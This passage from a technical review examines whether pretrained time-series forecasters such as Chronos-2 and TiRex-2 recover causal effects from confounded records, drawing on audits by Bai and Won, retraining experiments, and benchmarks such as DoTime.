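The noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. For a shop, $A$ could be the discount, $Y$ sales and $Z$ the temperature. Then $\beta$ is the effect of a discount on the same day's sales, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly temperature affects discounts and sales, respectively.

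Each system produces a confounded kind of record, in which $\alpha$ is above zero, and a randomised kind, in which $\alpha$ is zero, as if an experimenter chose the discounts at random. The forecaster reads 512 steps and forecasts the next 64 under two plans, one higher than the other by one standard deviation of $A$ at every step. Its estimate of $\beta$ is the difference between the two forecasts at the first step, divided by the difference between the plans.

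The **confounding gap** is the average estimate from confounded records minus the average estimate from randomised records. Since $\beta$ is the same in both, a method that recovers it has a gap of zero. But a forecaster that ignores the control also has a gap of zero, so we read the gap alongside the estimate from the randomised records.

Bai shows that a gap is what we should expect from a forecaster trained on recorded data. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the mean outcome among recorded cases with the same history and the same path. The difference between two such forecasts is

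$$E[Y \mid H_t, a + \delta] - E[Y \mid H_t, a] = \text{effect of the change} + \text{confounding term}.$$

The confounding term is zero if the variables the forecaster conditions on block every back-door path between the planned values and the outcome, and is generally nonzero otherwise. This doesn't depend on the network's design, so a larger model with the same training objective would have the same problem.

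### Three versions of the record

Bai hides $Z$ from the forecaster, supplies it up to the forecast date, or supplies it over the horizon as well. For comparison, he works out what a least-squares regression fitted to the same record would estimate in each case.

When $Z$ is hidden, the regression estimates $\beta + \gamma\pi$, where $\pi$ is the coefficient on $A_t$ in a regression of $Z_{t-1}$ on $A_t$ and $Y_{t-1}$. The estimated effect of the control therefore includes part of the effect of $Z$. Even in a randomised record, $\pi$ is slightly negative because earlier values of $Z$ and $A$ both raise $Y_{t-1}$, and adjusting for a common effect makes its causes appear related, as adjusting for staying did in the factory example.

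When only the past of $Z$ is available, the regression estimates $\beta + \gamma g$, with

$$g = \frac{\text{Cov}(Z_{t-1}, A_t)}{\text{Var}(A_t)}.$$

The regression estimates the right coefficients because the record contains $Z$. But forecasting also requires future values of $Z$, which the regression predicts from the plan. When a planner enters a discount for next week, the forecast is therefore also based on hotter weather, which the planner isn't shown. In a randomised record, $g$ is zero.

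When the user supplies $Z$ over the horizon, the regression estimates $\beta$ and the gap is zero. With $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 1$, the formulas give these values:

| What the regression sees of $Z$ | Estimate, confounded record | Estimate, randomised record | Confounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Past values | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Past and future values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

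The middle row describes one way of filling in $Z$, which Bai calls a modelling choice. As explained earlier, past values of $Z$ are enough to adjust for it at the first step. Bai measures the gap at that step, so any gap in this case is avoidable.

### What the four forecasters returned

Bai ran Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 on 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.5, and TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 on nine. He then plotted each forecaster's gap against the regression's gap. A slope of 1 means the forecaster is as confounded as the regression.

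| Method | Slope, $Z$ hidden | Slope, past $Z$ only | Estimate of 1 from randomised record, $Z$ hidden | Gap left after supplying future $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 0.84 | 58% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 0.95 | 107% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | not applicable | 0.88 | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.26 | 1.62 | 1.32 | 88% |

None of the four did better than the regression, and three did worse. TabPFN-TS has no entry for past $Z$ because it drops covariates without future values. TimesFM-2.5 reads only one series, so its covariates go through an add-on called XReg, which fits a linear regression to the record and leaves TimesFM to forecast the remainder. Without XReg, TimesFM-2.5 returned the same forecast for every plan, and its gap was zero for that reason. (TimesFM-3, which reads covariates directly, was not part of the audit.)

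The clearest result comes from systems where the control has no effect ($\beta = 0$). From confounded records with past $Z$, Chronos-2 returned an effect of 0.47, TiRex-2 0.48 and TimesFM-2.5 0.72, compared with 0.42 for the regression. TabPFN-TS returned 0.44 even when given the future of $Z$. From randomised records, all four returned about zero. They therefore give the right answer for a useless control only if the record comes from something like an experiment, and a user with such a record has much less need of the forecaster.

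Bai traces the slopes above 1 to a difference in what the forecasters estimate. The regression adjusts for yesterday's outcome. A cruder regression of $Y_t$ on $A_t$ alone has the slope

$$\beta + \gamma \frac{\text{Cov}(Z_{t-1}, A_t)}{\text{Var}(A_t)} + 0.5\, \frac{\text{Cov}(Y_{t-1}, A_t)}{\text{Var}(A_t)}.$$

The last term counts sales carried over from earlier days, many of them also hot and discounted, as an effect of today's discount. Measured against this cruder regression, the slopes with $Z$ hidden are 1.17 for Chronos-2, 0.95 for TiRex-2 and 1.01 for TimesFM-2.5. XReg is a regression of this kind, which also explains why TimesFM-2.5 overshoots on randomised records, where the formula gives 1.33 and Bai measured 1.32.

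A longer record does not remove the error. With 2,048 steps of history, Chronos-2 still had a gap of 0.98 when $Z$ was hidden and 0.85 when its past was supplied. The error also does not depend on the system being linear. When Bai replaced the equations with nonlinear ones and the regression with a flexible one, the slopes with $Z$ hidden were 1.35 for Chronos-2 and 1.53 for TiRex-2.

Supplying the past of $Z$ barely changed the estimates. Chronos-2's average gap was 0.77 without it and 0.73 with it. The forecasters use a past-only covariate to predict the level of the outcome but not to correct the effect of the control.

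### Effects that the data cannot show and effects that the forecasters miss

When $Z$ is hidden, no method could avoid the forecaster's error. Bai separates this case from avoidable error with pairs of systems that look the same in the recorded data. In one pair, both systems have $A = Z + \text{noise}$, where $Z$ and the noise each have variance 1.

- In one system, $Y = A + Z + \text{noise}$, where the last noise term has a standard deviation of 2.5. The effect of $A$ is 1.
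- In the other, $Y = 3Z + \text{noise}$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect of $A$ is 0.

In both systems, the variance of $A$ is 2, the variance of $Y$ is 11.25 and their covariance is 3. With normal noise, these numbers determine the whole joint distribution, so nobody who sees only $A$ and $Y$ can tell the systems apart. Least squares, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 all returned nearly the same effect for both members of each pair, as they should.

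With $Z$ supplied over the horizon, the record determines the effect. Least squares recovered 100% of the difference between the paired effects, Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%. Chronos-2 partly adjusts for $Z$, while TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 hardly adjust. TiRex-2 gives so much weight to $Z$ that it gives too little to the control, and its estimate from randomised records falls from 0.97 with past $Z$ to 0.63 with future $Z$. So a retailer who supplies a perfect weather forecast along with the price plan would get a better effect estimate from Chronos-2 and a worse one from TiRex-2.

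Bai used **linear probes** to test whether the forecasters' internal activations contain the missing information. A linear probe is a simple linear model that learns to predict some quantity from a network's activations. From Chronos-2's activations, a probe could tell a randomised record from a confounded one 96% of the time, and it could predict the true effect on confounded records with an $R^2$ of 0.71 (1 would be perfect). For TiRex-2 the figures were 94% and 0.86. Bai concludes that the encoders hold what they need and the forecasts don't use it. The first half of that conclusion is fair, but the probes show only that the network has kept the information, not that it has worked out the effect. The probe learned from hundreds of records labelled with the true effect, and forecasting data never contain such labels. The same statistics computed directly from the raw record gave even better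 predictions (99.8% and 0.997).

### Two physical test rigs

Besides simulations, Bai used real sensor data from two devices in Causal Chambers, a public collection of small laboratory machines whose settings a computer changes at random. In the wind tunnel, the control is the load on the intake fan, the confounder is the load on the exhaust fan, and the outcome is air pressure. In the light tunnel, the control and confounder are red and green lamps, and the outcome is the reading of a light sensor.

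The computer moves each setting in a random walk, so the full dataset shows the true effect. But within a window of 576 steps, two random walks often drift together by chance, and the exhaust fan then confounds the effect of the intake fan.

On the wind tunnel, Chronos-2 returned 33% to 47% of the true effect and TiRex-2 returned 18% to 22%. On the light tunnel, Chronos-2 returned 56% to 84%. On both rigs, the forecasters' estimates hardly changed with the amount of chance confounding in the window, whereas the regression with past $Z$ absorbed all of it on the wind tunnel and about 40% of it on the light tunnel. So the forecasters mostly ignored the control here, rather than being confounded as they were in the simulations. Chance drift in one window is a weak stand-in for a manager who discounts on hot days year after year, so we can't tell from these rigs how the forecasters would handle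 that kind of real record.

### Inputs without any confounding

*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) reports an under-response like the one on the rigs. The test systems are machines driven by an outside input, such as a spring pushed by a motor. The recorded input is random noise chosen by the experimenter, so nothing confounds it and it does not react to the output. A forecaster that fails here has not learned how the output responds to the input.

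Each forecaster read 1,024 steps and forecast the next 128, first for the original future input and then for six alternatives, including half the input, double the input and no input. Won compared the predicted change in output with the true change using two measures. Sensitivity is the size of the predicted change divided by the size of the true one. The what-if error also includes mistakes in timing and shape. It is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for a forecast that does not change when the input does.

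TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS had errors of about 1.00 on every system and sensitivity below 0.15. Their standard set-up relates the output at each step to the input at the same step. A spring moves after the push, so a same-step relation misses nearly all of the response. Won confirmed this by adding 32 delayed copies of the input as extra covariates. TimesFM-2.5's sensitivity rose to 0.81 to 1.08, but its error on the simulated systems was still 0.40 to 0.87.

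Chronos-2 does use the input's history. Its predicted changes went in the right direction but were only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size, and its errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.80. For a simple oscillator, the error fell from 0.94 with 128 steps of history to 0.57 with 8,192. A linear regression on past inputs and outputs, a standard engineering method, reached 0.02 with 256 steps. Chronos-2's response also had the wrong shape over time, so even the best possible scaling would leave an error of 0.56.

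Chronos-2 improved when the recorded output was noisier. As the noise rose from 0 to 30% of the output's standard deviation, Chronos-2's error on the oscillator fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while the regression's rose from 0.00 to 0.36. Won used this to improve forecasts without any training, by adding random noise to the recorded output, forecasting four times and averaging the results. This cut the error on the oscillator from 0.67 to 0.36 and helped on all six types of simulated system. Noise may help because Chronos-2's training data contains nothing like clean responses to a random input.

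### Why the size of a response is not a diagnosis

Won found that Chronos-2 responds too little, and Bai found that it responds too much. Both are right because Chronos-2 makes two errors at once: it shrinks the effect it finds in the record, and it adds the part of the association that comes from the common cause. The table shows Bai's results for nine combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, with past $Z$ supplied.

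| True effect | Least squares, confounded record | Chronos-2, confounded record | Chronos-2, randomised record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| −1 | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.80 |

In the last row, the common cause acts in the opposite direction to the effect. Chronos-2 returns −0.42, less than half the true effect. Most of the shortfall is due to confounding, since the model returns −0.80 on the randomised record. Someone who saw only the −0.42 would attribute the shortfall to the shrinkage that Won describes.

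The errors can also cancel. Suppose a discount truly sells 10 extra tubs of ice cream, and a forecaster predicts only 60% of any effect but adds 4 tubs due to hot weather. Its forecast of 10 extra tubs is correct. If the shop then picks its discount days at random and the forecaster reads the new record, the forecast drops to 6, although customers respond to discounts as before.

Separating the errors requires two records of the same system, one in which the control was randomised and one in which it was not. The randomised record shows the shrinkage, and the difference between the estimates from the two records shows the confounding. WhatIf-Bench cannot be used to measure the confounding, because Ashok and colleagues randomise the covariates in every task.

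Few users have both records. Bai tried the audit on a public dataset from an electricity transformer, but the result was inconclusive because the amount of confounding hardly varied between windows. The regression estimated an effect of −0.25, while Chronos-2 estimated +0.08. When two methods disagree about the sign and the record has no randomised stretch, only an experiment can settle the disagreement.

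### Training on randomised series

If training on recorded data causes the problem, other training data might fix it. Bai trained Chronos-2 further on 3,000 synthetic series from the system above, all with a randomised control. This took five to eight minutes on a laptop's graphics chip. The training objective was still ordinary forecasting, but in these series the control carries no information about $Z$, so a forecaster can only reduce its error by learning the control's own effect.

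In the first version of the synthetic series, all effects were positive, and Chronos-2 learned to predict that controls always help. It estimated an effect of 0.24 for a control that had none, even from a randomised record. This error disappeared when Bai added series with zero and negative effects. He also found that training with only the past of $Z$ left much of the gap when users supplied its future, so later versions train both with and without the future of $Z$.

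The extra training made Chronos-2 worse at ordinary forecasting. Bai measured this on 200 hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Most of the decline came from forgetting, and he reduced it by mixing in synthetic series of the type on which Chronos-2 had originally trained. He also tried low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

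| Version of Chronos-2 | Gap removed, past $Z$ | Gap removed, future $Z$ | Effect returned for a useless control | Rise in forecast error (mean, median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.47 | |
| All parameters retrained | 78% | 82% | 0.25 | 47%, 10% |
| The same, with series like the original training data | 83% | 82% | 0.32 | 10%, 11% |
| Low-rank adaptation, with series like the original training data | 54% | 63% | 0.41 | 1%, 2% |

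Before running any forecaster, Bai defined success as removing at least half the gap while raising forecast error by at most 5%. The last version met this standard in three training runs with different random seeds, but it still returns an effect of 0.41 for a control that does nothing. With a true effect of 1, its estimate from confounded records fell from 1.72 to 1.46, close to the regression's 1.42. A planner would therefore still get a confounded answer, but one only about as confounded as the regression's. The fully retrained versions give estimates below the regression's, but have greater drawbacks.

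The repair carries over to some new conditions. Full retraining removed 78% of the gap for common causes stronger than any in the training series, and it cut the gap on the curved system from 0.57 to 0.15 with $Z$ hidden. It removed only 15% of the gap with past $Z$ when the true effect was negative and the common cause pushed the other way. On the light tunnel, the retrained model returned 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect, so its scale needs testing on any new system.

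Fixes applied at forecast time did little. Bai gave Chronos-2 up to eight extra example series from randomised records, which made its estimates from randomised records more accurate but left its estimates from confounded records unchanged. Adding a flag to mark the plan as an intervention had no useful effect, because the model had not learned in training what the flag meant.

Won's repair looks similar but addresses the other error. After 26 minutes of training on 3,000 simulated machines, Chronos-2 predicted 0.83 to 0.96 of the true response, and its error on the oscillator fell from 0.67 to 0.17. A much smaller specialised network trained on the same series came close, so most of the gain comes from the data. On Silverbox, a recording of a real electronic circuit, the error in forecasting the output rose from 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.08 for the engineering regression. The circuit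 oscillates faster than any machine in the training set, which partly explains the failure. Won's version also lost forecasting skill on M4, and mixing in unrelated series did not prevent the loss. Bai got the same result with real series, and only series like the original training data helped.

### DoTime

Each repair comes with synthetic test systems that suit it. DoTime, the simulator from Thumm and colleagues, gives an outside check. It draws random causal systems with 3 to 10 variables and delays of up to three steps, then simulates each with and without an intervention on one variable.

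The most relevant part is a set of about 10,800 tasks in eight causal structures. One has no confounding, as in a randomized trial. Several have a recorded common cause of treatment and outcome, and in one of these the treatment has no effect, so a method that relies on the association will wrongly report one. Others involve mediators or an **instrumental variable**, which affects the outcome only through the treatment. The last has a hidden common cause that makes the effect impossible to determine, and is used to measure how badly a method fails. Three other sets cover systems that switch between regimes, interventions in continuous time, and 100,000 general training examples.

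DoTime scores the error of the predicted outcome and the share of cases with the right direction. The error barely separates good methods from bad ones, because random noise makes up most of it. The share with the right direction is not much better on its own. Predicting the average of the past outcomes got the direction right 67% of the time on the eight structures, compared with 66% for a network that Thumm and colleagues trained on interventions.

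They therefore compare two networks of the same size, one trained on interventions and one on recorded data only. The second got 57%. In a closer test on three structures, with three training runs each, the network trained on interventions was ahead in all nine comparisons, by 9 percentage points on average. They also gave Chronos-2 the imposed value as a known-future covariate, and its accuracy was 62% in the interventional condition and 63% in the observational one. The advantage seems to come from training on interventions, not from knowing the planned value at forecast time.

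Bai ran a later version of the same set, with a score for the direction of the effect. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted the level of the outcome better than any other method except the one given the answer. They scored 68% and 67% on direction, below the 77% of a plain regression without adjustment. Bai's retraining raised Chronos-2 to 71% without reducing its accuracy on the level. The gain is modest, but his training series did not include DoTime's nonlinear systems.

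DoTime has weaknesses as a benchmark. In 4.6% of the tasks in the eight structures, and in 28.7% of the 100,000 general examples, the simulation diverged and the program replaced the series with zeros. All the data are also synthetic, generated from random causal graphs that may not resemble a shop or a hospital.

### The missing test of feedback

Neither the control nor the outcome affects Bai's common cause $Z$, and the outcome doesn't affect the control. Supplying $Z$ over the horizon is therefore enough to make direct conditioning agree with the g-formula, and the audit doesn't cover records in which people react to the outcome during the horizon. DoTime's eight structures don't include such reactions either.

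In the closest experiment, *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) simulated adults with type 1 diabetes whose insulin pumps follow Control-IQ, a commercial algorithm that gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. They trained seven forecasters on the simulated records. Then they changed the future insulin of virtual patients outside the training set and compared the forecast response four hours later with the simulator's true response.

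For changes in background insulin, six of the seven forecasters got the direction right in only 5% to 10% of cases, usually forecasting that more insulin would raise glucose. The seventh could not respond to insulin at all. In the records, background insulin and later glucose have a correlation of +0.45, because the pump delivers more insulin when glucose is rising. When the researchers changed the insulin themselves, the correlation was −0.93. The forecasters did better on single large doses, where the best got the direction right 86% of the time.

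One of the six forecasters predicts glucose one step ahead from past glucose and insulin, then runs forward with the planned insulin, much as recursive simulation does. It got the direction right in 5% of cases. This does not contradict the g-formula, which requires a record of everything the pump and its user react to. Meals raise glucose and prompt insulin, but the model has no data on them. Positivity is also doubtful, because an algorithm that follows fixed rules gives nearly the same insulin whenever the history is the same. The experiment therefore mixes feedback with at least one other problem. It also used forecasters trained from scratch.

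Heating and cooling raise the same issue, because a thermostat reacts to the temperature it controls. *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) simulated buildings twice with the same weather and different thermostat settings. Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecaster without covariates, cannot respond to heating. With covariates added, the predicted effect had the right sign 78% of the time for heating in Chicago and 68% for cooling in Phoenix. Covariates also reduced the error in the effect, from 1.44 to 0.91 degrees in Chicago and from 0.64 to 0.33 in Phoenix, although Wang writes in the abstract that they made the response worse. A simple physical model fitted to ordinary operating data got the sign of the cooling effect right 1% of the time.

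*CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, November 2026) is a newer audit that tests six pretrained forecasters on 88,476 series. It measures how error changes when a plan contains a dose or treatment absent from the history, and error rose in 52 of 54 comparisons. In two of its four datasets, simulated doctors react to the size of a tumour or to a patient's recent outcomes, but the benchmark does not vary the strength of that reaction, so its share of the error is unknown. The simulated treatments also seem to keep reacting during the forecast window. If so, the treatment path given to the forecaster contains clues about the outcome, and the benchmark rewards forecasters for using them.

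None of these experiments isolates the feedback error in a pretrained forecaster. A small change to Bai's system would do it. Remove $Z$ and let the control react to the outcome:

$$A_t = Y_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad Y_t = -A_t + 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + \text{noise},$$

with noise of variance 1. This is a crude insulin pump. Raising the control by one unit at each of two steps lowers the outcome at the second step by 1.5. A forecaster that conditions on the whole path would forecast a fall of 1.0, because a high second dose suggests that the first outcome was high. Nothing is hidden, and every dose is possible after every history. Running the same forecaster one step at a time, with random draws, should bring the answer back to 1.5, apart from the shrinkage that a randomised control would reveal.

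When Bai altered only the second half of a plan, the forecasts of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 for the first half hardly changed. In a system with feedback, their forecasts for the first step should therefore be roughly right, and the error should begin at the second step.
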